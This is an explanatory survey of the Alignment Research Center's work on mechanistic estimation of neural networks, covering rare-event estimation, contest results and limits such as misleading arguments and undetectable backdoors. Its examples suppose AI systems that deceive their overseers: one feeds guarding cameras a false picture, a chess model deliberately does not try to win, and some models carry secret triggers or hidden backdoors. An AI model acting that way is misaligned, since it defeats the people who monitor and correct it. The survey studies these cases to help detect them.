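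ARC replied that the target is the real success rate. The explanation would take facts about the environment as given, for example that typing an expression into a calculator returns the right answer. E would learn these facts by predicting intermediate results such as the calculator's output. The estimate would therefore be only as reliable as the learned facts. A calculator that was right a million times might still fail on some unusual input, and the estimator would be relying on an inference from past successes, which it is never allowed to make about the network.

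People could write the explanations for some tools themselves. Christiano discussed a hand-written chess program and conjectured that explaining it by hand would not be much harder than designing it. The same might be true of a calculator, but probably not of the web, because nobody designed its contents.

### Explanations that appeal to goals

People often explain events by what someone is trying to do. Matolcsi expects a shop to have food on its shelves because the staff are competent and stocking them is their job, although he does not know where they buy the food. He saw no other concise way to explain such things in a world full of agents.

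Suppose an AI guards a diamond that its owners watch through cameras. The cameras always show a diamond, and one explanation is that the AI is competent and wants them to show one. This explanation is equally true of an AI that protects the diamond and of one that sells it and feeds the cameras a false picture.

ARC's new rule forbids this shortcut inside the network, because a goal is part of the computation and E has to explain how the goal produces actions. Christiano's example is a chess model that sometimes does not try to win. The estimator would give a lower chance of winning in those games, because the explanation covers the mechanisms by which trying leads to winning, but it would never explicitly identify the model as not trying. The diamond's owners could ask for the chance that a thorough investigation would find something badly wrong. Christiano calls questions of this kind "far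 from bulletproof", since an AI might ensure that no investigation found anything.

If the AI hires people or builds another AI to guard the diamond, an explanation of its own weights cannot show what they will do. ARC agrees with Matolcsi about this. The AI would be just as uncertain as its owners, and ARC does not promise that an aligned AI will build aligned successors. The claim therefore covers only the systems developers train now, and the behavior of the shop assistants, the contractors and the second AI must still be predicted from experience.

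### Why samples of the world are acceptable

Several of these replies assume that we may learn about the world from samples, but not about the network. No analysis of a network could show how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice, so that has to be learned by counting requests. Winer, writing for the Alignment Research Center, justifies the different treatment by arguing that gradient descent has heavily optimised a model's weights to look good to its developers, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised nature that way.

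His simplest example is an input x that follows a normal distribution with known variance and unknown mean. A statistician uses samples to estimate the mean, then calculates the network's average output from its structure. Suppose the standard deviation is 1, the true mean is 0, and the network fails whenever x is above 6, which happens about once in a billion inputs. With 10,000 samples, the error in the mean is typically about 0.01, so the calculated failure rate is within about 6% of the true rate. Running the network on the same 10,000 inputs would almost certainly show no failures.

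This precision depends on x being exactly normal, even far from the mean. Suppose one input in a million comes from some other source and is always above 6. The true failure rate is then about 1,000 times the estimate, and there is a 99% chance that none of the 10,000 samples came from that source. Knowing the network's structure doesn't help, because the error is in the assumed distribution of x.

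Winer makes an exception for data poisoning, where someone plants misleading examples in the data. This exception could be large, because an AI system may read text written by other AI systems and work with people who stand to gain by deceiving it, and his reason for trusting nature doesn't apply to them. He also writes that ARC has spent very little time on learning from real data, though he now sees it as a series of well-defined technical questions. ARC expects that if it fails, it will probably do so earlier, on networks in purely computational settings.

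### Evidence from very small networks

AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, provides such settings. Its networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters and fall into four families, each trained on a different simple task. ARC has spent by far the most time on the family that finds the position of the second-largest number in a list. These are recurrent networks, which read the list one number at a time and update a small memory as they go.

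ARC tests an explanation by using it to estimate the network's accuracy. It then compares the estimate's squared error with the computation used, and checks whether sampling would have done better. This method has mostly replaced surprise accounting. Since a single estimate can be right by luck, ARC averages the error over many versions of the network. It makes these versions by adding noise to the weights or by retraining from other seeds, which takes more computation.

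| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | Estimate compared with sampling | Accuracy of a version built by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | Far more efficient | 100% |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly equal | 99.99% |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | No adequate estimate | 99% |

For the smallest network, a few operations gave an estimate that would have taken tens of thousands of samples to match. The advantage was gone at 32 parameters.

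The network with 432 parameters has a memory of 16 neurons, and ARC worked out roughly what five of them do. Two keep track of the largest number so far. One holds the largest of the numbers before the latest one, and the other holds the amount by which the latest number exceeded it. If the list is 3, 9, 7, they hold 3 and 6 after the second number, then 9 and 0 after the third. Two more neurons compute the largest number with one recent position left out. This is useful because leaving out the 9 here gives 7, the second-largest number.

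ARC used this idea to build a 22-neuron network that leaves out each position in turn and is right 99% of the time. But most of the neurons in the trained network do not correspond to neurons in that design. Eleven of them have dense connections that ARC could not untangle, and the errors in ARC's approximations grow as the neurons become more complex. ARC would consider matching sampling on most of the larger networks in AlgZoo a major breakthrough. GPT-3 has about 400 million times as many parameters as the 432-parameter network.

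AlgZoo is also weaker evidence about E than it seems, because people found all these explanations by studying the weights of trained networks. Nobody has shown an algorithm that builds an explanation while the network trains. Christiano wrote in August 2026 that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest networks, in ARC's sense of "explain", and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone.

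In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, a reader claimed to have calculated the accuracy of the 432-parameter network exactly from its weights, but kept the code private. The reported figure matches a sampled one to six decimal places. Sampling would normally need well over 100 billion runs to be that accurate, so both figures may have come from the same test inputs. If so, the calculation is not mechanistic and does not meet ARC's challenge.

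### A network with one trained layer

The closest result to a working E concerns a network with one very wide hidden layer. The first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the second layer's weights, v, to match a target function. The Alignment Research Center split the task in two. First, the estimator has to match sampling for every possible v, given a suitable explanation. Second, E has to produce that explanation from a record of training, in time proportional to the record's length.

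Cumulant propagation usually tracks relationships among small groups of units and ignores larger groups. This can fail here, because a badly chosen v can make the relationships among large groups the most important ones. ARC instead approximates the network's output, before the final activation function, by a polynomial in the inputs. With a single input z that follows the standard normal distribution, a simple case is

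f(z) = a + bz + c(z² − 1).

The average of f is a and its variance is b² + 2c², so the coefficients give both without sampling. Similar formulas give the higher cumulants, and the estimator can use all of these to calculate the average of the network's final output.

ARC puts the coefficients in the explanation and believes that E can learn them in parallel with training. There is good reason to expect this because the polynomial is linear in v, so whenever training changes v, E can add the corresponding change to each coefficient. The relationship would be more complicated if the first layer also changed.

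The estimator is unfinished. With many inputs, the formulas for the cumulants become infinite sums. If the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, there is time to add up enough terms by brute force. For layers that are large but not enormous, ARC was still looking for a faster method in 2025, and it thought the eventual algorithm might be slower than sampling in practice. It had not extended the approach to deeper networks, ordinary widths or networks with both layers trained.

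In May 2026 ARC published a method that beats sampling on wide networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the larger project to a proof by induction (MLPs, or multilayer perceptrons, are plain networks made of successive layers). Random networks are the base case, because training starts from random weights. The inductive step would be an algorithm that updates the explanation after each step of training, as in Christiano's early argument. ARC expects the inductive step to be much harder than the base case.

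ARC has not found that algorithm. The accompanying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), gives good guarantees only for untrained networks. ARC also trained a small network using mechanistic estimates in place of samples, but this did not outperform ordinary training, and ARC expects the method to stop working well as training goes on.

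One idea for the inductive step is to learn a compressed description of the weights during training. ARC's researchers are unsure whether E would have time to find one, and they have found a flaw in the simplest version. A network might begin by applying a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse, to its weights. The structure that matters could then be in the function's output, and a compressed description of the weights would miss it.

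## How accurate the estimates are, and whether accuracy reaches very rare events

Training has not shaped a network with random weights, so it has no structure of this kind for a description to miss. ARC's clearest successes concern random objects like this. In all of them, the explanation π is empty and the estimator works from the weights alone. They show how well an estimator handles randomness, which it must also do in a trained network once an explanation has covered the structure. They are not evidence that explanations of trained networks exist or that anyone can find them.

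### Half-spaces and random products

The first problem that ARC solved under the matching sampling principle is to measure the fraction of an n-dimensional sphere that lies in the intersection of k random half-spaces. Each half-space is one side of a random plane through the sphere's centre, so it contains half of the sphere.

Presuming independence gives an estimate of 2⁻ᵏ. This is right on average over all choices of planes but usually wrong for any particular choice. For example, if the directions that define two half-spaces are 60 degrees apart, their intersection is a wedge of 120 degrees, which is a third of the sphere rather than the quarter that independence predicts.

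The Alignment Research Center's estimator approximates the average of a function that equals 1 inside the intersection of the half-spaces and 0 outside. It adds the half-spaces one at a time. After each step, it replaces the function with the best-fitting polynomial of limited degree, and it then calculates the average of the last polynomial exactly. The degree d is the largest whole number for which nᵈ is at most 1/ε², the number of samples to match. In n = 100 dimensions, the degree is 2 for matching 10,000 samples and 3 for matching a million. The hard part was fitting these polynomials in no more time than sampling takes.

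A point lies in the intersection if k separate tests all return 1, so the fraction of points in the intersection is the average of a product of k random functions. ARC has since developed fairly general methods for estimating averages of random products. These methods can be used to estimate how often a random logical formula is true, or to estimate the permanent of a matrix of random +1s and −1s. The permanent has the same formula as the determinant, except that all the terms are added instead of some being subtracted.

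These methods rely on the planes, formulas and matrices being random in a simple way. In 2025, ARC had no general solution for half-spaces whose directions follow an arbitrary bell-shaped distribution. It also did not know whether half-spaces chosen by a learning algorithm would need an explanation.

### Networks with random weights

ARC's 2026 method for random MLPs estimates a network's average output without running the network. It is a form of cumulant propagation, which carries averages, covariances and higher-order relationships from layer to layer. Every layer has width n. The inputs follow the standard normal distribution, and the weights follow a normal distribution with variance 2/n, a common choice that keeps the variance of the outputs around 1.

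One run of such a network, with width n, takes on the order of n² operations per layer, so averaging 1/ε² runs takes time proportional to n²/ε². ARC's algorithm reaches a comparable squared error in time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n. The guarantee holds for a fixed number of layers and a large enough width, provided that the number of runs to match, 1/ε², grows at least as fast as n².

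This kind of guarantee leaves open how wide a network must be, so ARC also measured the error at a realistic width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, its best algorithms had lower error than sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they matched sampling's squared error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They often took longer to run, however, because ARC had not seriously tried to optimize them for hardware.

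Depth may be a more fundamental limit than slow code, which can be fixed. As networks get deeper, the compute and error of ARC's method grow faster than those of sampling, and ARC has not matched sampling on random networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC opened a public contest, run with the competition platform AIcrowd, to improve on ARC's method. Contestants submit an algorithm that takes the weights of a random MLP and estimates the average output of each unit. AIcrowd compares the estimates for the last layer with averages from a very large number of runs of the network. The score is the squared error multiplied by the fraction of the allowed compute that the algorithm used. This fraction has a minimum value, so a crude method can't win just by using very little compute.

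The rules allow sampling as well as methods that read the weights. ARC wrote at the start that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling.

In Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge, however, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The networks in that phase had 32 layers of 256 units, up from 8 layers of the same width in the warm-up round, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026). The organisers then switched to networks with 16 layers of 1,024 units to make methods like cumulant propagation more competitive.

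*A technique census of Phase 1*, an unofficial survey written by a contestant with the help of a language model, reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method shrank from a factor of 46 at 4 layers to 1.3 at 32 layers. The method, which tracks relationships among up to three units, also became unstable at 32 layers. The fourth-order version ran out of memory on a machine with 122 gigabytes. One contestant traced the trouble to small errors that each layer introduces in the estimated averages. Later layers neither shrink nor enlarge these errors, so they add up over all 32 layers.

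Some contestants got better results by combining the two approaches. They calculated the average of a middle layer from the weights and used it to correct for random error in their samples. In one test this reduced the variance of the sampling estimate by a factor of about 2.4.

Cumulant methods have done much better in the second phase. In *Everything we tried*, the contestant 504aldo reported a score about 200 times better than that of pure sampling. ARC's third-order method would have needed 3.7 times the allowed computation on these networks, so most of 504aldo's work went into reducing the computation it required. A language model wrote all of the code under 504aldo's direction.

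| Networks | Width | Layers | Width divided by layers | Better approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC's own test | 256 | 4 | 64 | Cumulant propagation |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 8 | Sampling |
| Phase 2, provisional | 1,024 | 16 | 64 | Cumulant propagation |

Cumulant propagation did well when the networks were 64 times as wide as they were deep and badly when they were only eight times as wide. This pattern fits ARC's own account of its method's limits, though it rests on only three cases. The figures come from the September leaderboard, which may change because Phase 2 accepts submissions until 17 October 2026 and the final ranking will use networks that no contestant has seen.

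Some of the improvement came from unexplained patterns. 504aldo replaced an expensive part of the fourth-order calculation with the covariances multiplied by one constant per layer, which roughly halved the squared error. The constants came from measurements on eight networks, and 504aldo does not know why the shortcut works. In Phase 1, another contestant cut the squared error of covariance propagation to about a third by multiplying its answers by 0.992. Constants like these work because all the networks in the contest are random in the same way. They would work poorly on a trained network unlike any already measured.

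The contest also measures only how accurate the averages are. 504aldo's squared error of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ corresponds to a typical error of 0.00015 in each unit's average output. That is excellent for an output of ordinary size, but if the output were the probability of a catastrophe, the same error would amount to 150,000 catastrophes in a billion uses.

### Why matching sampling does not bound a rare event

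The matching sampling principle has the same weakness. It requires an estimator to be at least as accurate as sampling, but sampling is very bad at estimating the probability of rare events.

Suppose the network M, including its catastrophe detector, outputs 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The variance of its output is p(1 − p). If the estimator has to match the accuracy of n samples, then ε² = 1/n, and its squared error can be at most p(1 − p)/n.

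Now consider an estimator that ignores the network and always answers 0. Its squared error is p², so it meets the limit whenever

p² ≤ p(1 − p)/n,

which simplifies to

p ≤ 1/(n + 1).

With n = 10,000, the zero estimator passes for every network that fails less than about once in 10,000 runs. A network at that threshold would cause about 100,000 catastrophes in a billion uses.

For a much rarer event, take p = 10⁻¹² and the same n. The permitted error is

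√(10⁻¹² / 10⁴) = 10⁻⁸,

which is ten thousand times p. An estimator could answer 0, or 10⁻¹², or nearly 10⁻⁸, and all of these would count as matching sampling. Over a billion uses, the true rate gives a 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe, but a rate of 10⁻⁸ gives about ten catastrophes. To bring the permitted error down to p itself, the estimator would have to match about 10¹² samples. To bring it down to a tenth of p, it would have to match 10¹⁴.

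Giving catastrophes a huge penalty doesn't help. If each one counts as a loss of a million instead of one, the average loss and the permitted error both become a million times larger.

For example, the intersection of 40 random half-spaces covers 2⁻⁴⁰ of the sphere on average, or about 10⁻¹². In high dimensions, an estimator that always outputs zero could be as accurate on this problem as sampling 10,000 points.

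ARC could disqualify the zero estimator as not mechanistic, since its output isn't deduced from the network's structure. But an estimator that analyzed the network carefully and missed its only harmful branch would also output 0. Both would have the same error, so the error limit couldn't be used to distinguish them.

If an estimator were certain to meet this limit on the network in question, an estimate of 0 would mean that p is at most 1/(n + 1). That is about as strong as the guarantee from testing, where n tests without a failure give an upper bound of 3/n with 95% confidence. The principle offers less than this, because it guarantees the accuracy only on average over contexts, or over both contexts and training runs.

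### The hope of doing much better

ARC sets the standard this low because no estimator can do much better on some networks. One example is the circuit whose output depends on only ten of its input bits, which leaves 1,024 cases to check. An estimator with time for 512 of them can count those and guess one half for the rest. Its typical error is about 0.011, half the 0.022 or so from drawing 512 random samples. If the remaining cases have no pattern, no explanation could reduce the error much further.

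The Alignment Research Center expects trained networks to be different. It hopes that an estimator good enough to match sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on highly structured ones. It illustrates this with the three independent conditions, which turned a task of 10¹⁸ runs into one of about three million. The advantage should be large unless the required error is tiny, because at very high precision the leftover random details start to matter, and an explanation does not help with those.

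This is an argument from examples, and it holds only if the estimator can exploit the kind of structure the network has. An estimator can match sampling on every network without benefiting from the structure in some of them. ARC's evidence from trained networks is also limited. In AlgZoo, the large advantage over sampling at 10 parameters had disappeared by 32 parameters.

Experiments on random networks offer some better evidence about rare events. ARC compared its method with sampling at estimating the probabilities of unlikely outputs, giving both about the same amount of arithmetic. With about as much arithmetic as N runs of the network, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. For example, with the arithmetic of 10,000 runs, it could estimate the probability of a one-in-a-million event to within 30%, while sampling would have only a 1% chance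 of seeing the event at all.

This is better than sampling, and the zero estimator could not have achieved it because its relative error is always 100%. But the same amount of computation can estimate probabilities only 100 times smaller than sampling can, and only in some cases. At that ratio, estimating a probability of 10⁻¹² would still take as much arithmetic as ten billion runs of the network.

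The method can do this because it carries an approximate probability distribution through the network, and the tail of a distribution follows from its overall shape if that shape is simple enough. In a wide random network, each unit's activity is nearly Gaussian, and the estimator tracks the largest departures from that. ARC acknowledges that training can make particular higher-order departures much more important. The estimator would then need an explanation of which ones to track.

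If an estimator worked for very rare events in trained networks, ARC would also use it for training. Ordinary training might never sample a dangerous event that happens once in a billion inputs, and so would do nothing to prevent it. Training on a mechanistic estimate could detect how the event might come about and adjust the weights to make it less likely, though this might make ordinary performance somewhat worse. ARC thinks this would be valuable even if it were no more efficient overall, because the event might become far more common once the model is in use.

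### Rare outputs of small language models

ARC's main experiment on rare events in trained networks is older than the matching sampling principle. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested four methods for estimating how often a random input would lead a model to pick a particular unlikely token (a word or piece of a word). The models were transformers with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and computer code. Given an input, each model picks the most likely next token from a vocabulary of 48,262.

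Wu and Hilton used eight kinds of random input, each between 21 and 34 tokens long, including strings of hexadecimal characters, Python code, English words and Spanish words. They drew each token independently, so the English inputs were jumbles of words. They developed the methods on four kinds and kept the other four for a final test, which gave qualitatively the same results.

The true probabilities come from running each model on 2³² random inputs, or about 4.3 billion. The 256 tokens chosen for each model and kind of input had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 2¹⁶ times, or 65,536, which is too few for most of these tokens to turn up even once in random sampling. The true values are themselves rough at the bottom of the range, because a token with a probability of one in a billion would turn up only about four times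 in 4.3 billion runs, give or take two.

Two of the methods use *importance sampling*. They draw inputs from a new distribution q that makes the target token more likely, then correct for having done so. If p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of input x under the original and new distributions, and t is the target token, then

P(M(x) = t) = average over x from q of [p(x)/q(x)] × 1[M(x) = t],

where the last factor is 1 if the model outputs t and 0 otherwise. Suppose the target has a probability of one in a billion, and q makes every input that produces it a million times more common. About 66 of 65,536 runs will then produce the target. Each of these counts as only a millionth of a hit, which brings the estimate back to about one in a billion.

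Finding a good q is difficult. *Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* (ITGIS) calculates how much each possible token at each position tends to raise the model's score for the target, and samples the helpful tokens more often. It treats the positions separately, so it can miss the effects of combinations, as when a target becomes likely only if the last two tokens are the same. *Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* (MHIS) can find such combinations. It moves randomly from input to input, changing one token at a time, and spends most of its time on inputs that give the target a high score. Wu and Hilton adapted its way of proposing changes from an algorithm for jailbreaking language models.

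The other two methods use *activation extrapolation*. They run the model on ordinary random inputs, fit a distribution to its internal activity or its scores, and calculate how often that distribution would produce the target. They do not need to find any input that makes the model produce the target.

*Gaussian Logit Difference* (GLD) is the simpler of these. On each input, it records how far the target's score falls below the highest score. It then fits a bell curve to these differences and uses the curve's tail to estimate how often the target would have the highest score.

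*Quadratic Logit Decomposition* (QLD) takes the vector of activity just before the model computes its scores and splits it into two parts that are uncorrelated across the samples. It applies the presumption of independence to these parts, which lets it combine the first part from any input with the second part from any other. From 65,536 real samples it gets 65,536², or about 4.3 billion, artificial ones. It then uses a sorting trick to count how many would produce the target without checking them one by one.

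QLD is not a mechanistic estimator by ARC's later standard, because it estimates the distribution of each part from random samples. It is closer to a test of whether independence is a useful assumption in the tail.

### Scoring an estimate of a rare event

Wu and Hilton could not score the methods by squared error, for the same reason that the zero estimator passes the matching sampling test. They used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio between the true probability p and the estimate q (here a number, not a distribution):

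p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of about 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of about 6.7. As q approaches 0, the loss grows without limit, so the zero estimator would get the worst possible score. The heavier penalty for underestimates suits safety applications, where understating a risk is usually more dangerous than overstating it.

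Both importance sampling methods, ITGIS and MHIS, beat QLD on average, and QLD beat GLD. GLD was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token, which is about the best that plain sampling can do here. ITGIS was better on the smaller models and MHIS on the larger ones, probably because tokens interact in more complicated ways in larger models. The results also varied with the type of input. For example, MHIS did better on hexadecimal strings, and ITGIS did much better on Spanish.

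The scores somewhat overstate every method's accuracy. Many of the raw estimates were exactly 0, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula, axᶜ + b, choosing the three constants to minimise the loss (GLD used a different formula). They fitted the constants separately for each method and type of input, using tokens whose true probabilities they knew, and tested the result on a token left out of the fit. A developer worried about a catastrophe could fit the constants on harmless rare outputs, but would have to assume that the correction also held for the harmful one.

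The setting is also easier than the one that matters for preventing catastrophic behaviour. It involves a single output token, and a developer could block a dangerous token, whereas catastrophic behaviour would probably involve a long series of outputs or actions. The input tokens are also chosen independently, which is not true of real inputs.

Wu and Hilton remained interested in activation extrapolation even though importance sampling outperformed it. Importance sampling fails if nobody can find an input that triggers the behaviour, as with a model that computes a cryptographic hash. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate is also ordinary adversarial training, since it means finding bad inputs and training on them. Training a model to lower an estimate based on its internal activity could be a new way to reduce risk.

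ARC refocused its research in 2025 on competing with sampling, then returned to rare events in the 2026 paper on random networks. A safety case would need a mechanistic estimator that works on trained networks. The first of the two experiments used trained language models without a mechanistic estimator, and the second tested such an estimator only on untrained networks.

### Why an explanation can fit well and miss the tail

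GLD's poor results illustrate a general problem with estimating rare events from typical samples. Nearly all the samples that determine its bell curve come from the middle of the distribution, but the probability it is estimating depends on the far end. An explanation of a trained network could go wrong in the same way if the process that finds it rewards a good fit to typical behaviour.

Suppose an algorithm builds an explanation by predicting a unit's activity, and tries to minimize the average squared error. One feature of the network is active on half of all inputs and changes the unit's activity by 0.1. Leaving it out of the explanation adds 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005 to the average squared error. Another feature is active on one input in a million and changes the activity by 10, enough to set off a catastrophic action. Leaving it out adds 10⁻⁶ × 10² = 0.0001.

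The common feature therefore counts for 50 times as much in the fit, even though only the rare one matters for safety. An algorithm with limited room or time would include the common feature first and might never add the rare one. If it measured the fit on 10,000 samples, there would be a 99% chance that none of them activated the rare feature, and explanations with and without that feature would then fit equally well.

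Once the rare feature is missing, the estimator cannot recover it and might return an extremely low probability of catastrophe when the true rate is one in a million. More computation would only produce a more precise estimate for the wrong model.

The natural remedy is to give rare, dangerous inputs more weight in the fit, and ARC has proposed an objective that concentrates on rare events. If developers can already find such inputs, this should work well, but importance sampling or adversarial training would also work. If they can't, the objective has to use the network's internal workings to identify what is dangerous, and ARC has not shown how to do that for a trained network.

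Following the network through training may make rare features easier to find. Gradient descent probably built a feature that is rarely active in the finished network because it helped on some training examples, and an algorithm that follows training could record the feature at that point. This would not cover a harmful response that arises from an accidental combination of features, because training never had to build that response.

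### Ten random words

Matolcsi challenged ARC with the case of an input of ten random words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10⁴⁷ such inputs, and training will have included almost none of them. A model's response to one may depend on many weak interactions between features that rarely occur together. An explanation could leave out nearly all of these interactions and still look very good, because they contribute almost nothing to its fit on ordinary text.

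The reply is that the estimator only has to detect catastrophes that the model would cause deliberately, not predict everything the model does with ten random words. Detecting deliberate catastrophes is enough because a model is very unlikely to do anything so complicated by accident. Wu and Hilton add that this requires a definition of catastrophe strict enough to rule out accidents.

Suppose a catastrophe takes 20 correct steps, and a confused model has a 1-in-100 chance of getting each one right. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting all 20 right is 10⁻⁴⁰. But a model that has decided to cause the catastrophe, and is able to, would get most or all of them right, because the decision is a common cause of all 20 steps. An explanation that left out the decision would give an estimate near 10⁻⁴⁰, however often the model made it.

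The reply therefore makes the task smaller, but an explanation must still include whatever would lead the model to choose harm and how that choice would guide its actions. It can ignore most accidental interactions. There is some reason to expect a good fit to include much of what is needed. A capable model would use the same planning ability for ordinary tasks, so leaving it out would make the explanation less accurate on common inputs. In the example of the model that waits for 2032, the model also checks the date on every input, even though the result is always negative during training.

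The case is weaker when a single mistake could cause a disaster, as it might for a model that controls dangerous equipment, because accidents then count as well. It is also weaker when the condition for harm has almost no effect on the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs. For example, whoever trained the model might have chosen a particular sequence of ten random words as a secret trigger. A random input would match it about once in 10⁴⁷ tries, so fitting an explanation to typical behaviour would give practically no reason to include the trigger.

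## Whether hidden structure can defeat every estimator

A secret trigger can escape notice because it almost never affects the network's output. Other structure could go unnoticed even if the estimator examined every part of the network, because each part looks ordinary by itself. In an *adversarial coincidence*, parts that look independent combine to produce a catastrophe, like the three checks that shared one hidden cause.

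The Alignment Research Center gives a small example that Thomas Read suggested. The first layer of a network computes h(x), a complicated function of the input x that is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and passes on both x and the result. The second layer computes h(x) again and outputs 1 if the two results agree. They always agree, but an estimator that works one layer at a time and cannot analyze h treats them as independent coin flips and estimates the chance of agreement at one half. If a catastrophe required 40 such agreements, the estimator would put its probability at 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, even though it would always happen.

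An unexpected combination can arise by chance. Christiano and colleagues estimate about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, which chance alone can explain. Chance often causes errors of this size but very rarely enormous ones.

Training can also select for such a combination. It keeps whatever scores well, so it can bring together parts that would almost never fit together in a random network, without anyone intending it. A person or a capable model might also hide the connection on purpose. An estimator can allow for chance with a margin of error, and for selection if it is given information about what training selected. Deliberate concealment is harder to allow for because whoever hides the connection can use cryptography.

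### True facts that mislead

An explanation can mislead the estimator even if the network has no hidden structure. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses as its running example the sum of 20 digits, which are the sixth digits after the decimal point of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before any digit is calculated, the best guess for each is 4.5, so the estimate of the sum is 90. If the estimator is then given the digit for √101, which is 5, the estimate rises to 90.5, further from the true sum of 78.

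Now suppose someone gives the estimator only the digits that are 5 or more. There are nine, and they add up to 60. The estimator still uses 4.5 for each of the other eleven, so its estimate rises to 109.5. Giving it only the digits below 5 would lower the estimate to 58.5. In both cases, every fact is true and the arithmetic is correct.

An explanation of a network could describe everything that prevents a catastrophe but omit everything that causes one. Christiano and colleagues (2022) expect that anyone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some, however good the estimator is. They hope that such arguments will have little effect when the evidence is already strong. For example, once an estimator has a good argument about the number of twin primes, even further arguments chosen to mislead it shouldn't move its estimate far. They believe that any fully specified estimator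 that now exists would also accept bad arguments for false conclusions.

Surprise accounting would penalize a long list of one-sided facts. The 2024 paper notes that this penalty would help a search find better explanations but would not stop the estimator from being fooled. ARC's defence therefore depends on the process that produces the explanation, especially since the estimator may use advice it cannot verify.

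### Errors the estimator should not be able to predict

An estimator should raise its estimate if the information it already has indicates that the estimate is probably too low. Christiano and colleagues call this the principle of unpredictable errors. It comes from probability theory, where a rational person's best guess of their own future estimate is their present estimate, because if they expected it to rise, they would raise it now.

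Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. The simplest formal version of the principle, *iterated estimation*, is

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′).

In the digits example, an estimator that has not yet been given the digit for √101 should predict that its estimate will be 90 once it has that digit.

A stronger condition, *error orthogonality*, also involves the estimate of another quantity X:

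G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π₁) | Π₂) = 0,

where Π₁ and Π₂ are both contained in Π. This means that the estimate of X should not help to predict the error in the estimate of Y. If it did, adding some multiple of the X estimate to the Y estimate would improve it.

Both conditions require the estimator to estimate its own output, which makes them hard to use. An estimator could also satisfy iterated estimation by treating questions about itself as a special case, without reasoning any better about anything else. The conditions also concern fixed sets of arguments, whereas a person who reveals only the high digits chooses the arguments after seeing the answers.

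Christiano and colleagues therefore tried a condition called *accuracy*. It requires that, over some chosen distribution of problems, the average of

(Y − G(Y | Π)) × X

is zero, where X is a quantity that might predict the error. If X is always 1, this means only that errors in each direction cancel out on average. With several different Xs, the estimator has to combine the information in all of them correctly.

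Combining two heuristic arguments can be hard even for a simple problem, such as estimating the average product of n quantities that follow a joint bell curve with mean zero. The exact answer is a sum with one term for every way of dividing the quantities into pairs, which comes to about 655 million terms for 20 quantities. Christiano and colleagues show that when two arguments each add up a different part of this sum, finding the best weights for combining them is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. An obvious way to approximate the weights can take exponentially long.

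They also tried to estimate permanents by combining three estimates, based on a matrix's row totals, column totals and overall total. The best weights are easy to find, but the combined estimate can be negative even when the matrix has no negative entries and its permanent therefore cannot be negative. This happens for a 3 × 3 matrix with a single 1 and eight 0s. A different formula, which multiplies and divides the three estimates, avoids this problem but is not accurate in the required sense.

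The choice of distribution is also arbitrary. Christiano and colleagues concluded that accuracy was not an adequate substitute for the original conditions, and they had no satisfactory formal version of the principle. ARC therefore had no agreed rule for combining even two honest explanations, let alone explanations chosen to mislead, though these results don't rule out a good estimator.

### Hard problems without an adversary

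Some networks would defeat any efficient estimator designed to be accurate, even if nobody had hidden anything in them. In an appendix on complexity barriers, the Alignment Research Center illustrates this with a 3-SAT formula, a list of clauses such as "x₁ is true, or x₃ is false, or x₄ is true". An input satisfies the formula if every clause holds. Most computer scientists believe no efficient method can always tell whether a satisfying input exists, or approximate how many there are.

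Suppose an AI acts catastrophically whenever its input satisfies a formula F with 100 variables and 600 clauses. Each clause holds for 7/8 of random inputs, so treating the clauses as independent gives a probability of (7/8)⁶⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻³⁵. If the clauses of F are random, this estimate is right on average, and ARC considers it reasonable even though the true probability for a particular F may differ.

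Now suppose that training favours clauses with unnegated variables, so that F contains no negated variables. An input in which most variables are true will then satisfy many clauses at once. The average probability for such formulas is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 10²⁵ times the original estimate. An estimator given information about this preference could correct for it by calculating the probability separately for each number of true variables.

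ARC does not think that complexity barriers are fatal, because it doesn't need an exact answer for every formula, only an estimate that takes account of how training selected this one. ARC argues that training is itself proof that a process using about as much compute can have the necessary information. This seems a good answer to hardness that arises without design, but it does not settle what happens if someone designs a network to be hard to analyse.

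### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays another company to train a model for deciding on loans. The model does well on the bank's tests, but the company has added a backdoor. With a secret key, the company can make the model approve any application by changing the application very slightly.

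If the bank can run the model but cannot look inside it, the company can hide a backdoor in any classifier (a model that assigns inputs to categories). If standard digital signatures are secure, no efficient search will find even one input on which the altered model and the original give different answers.

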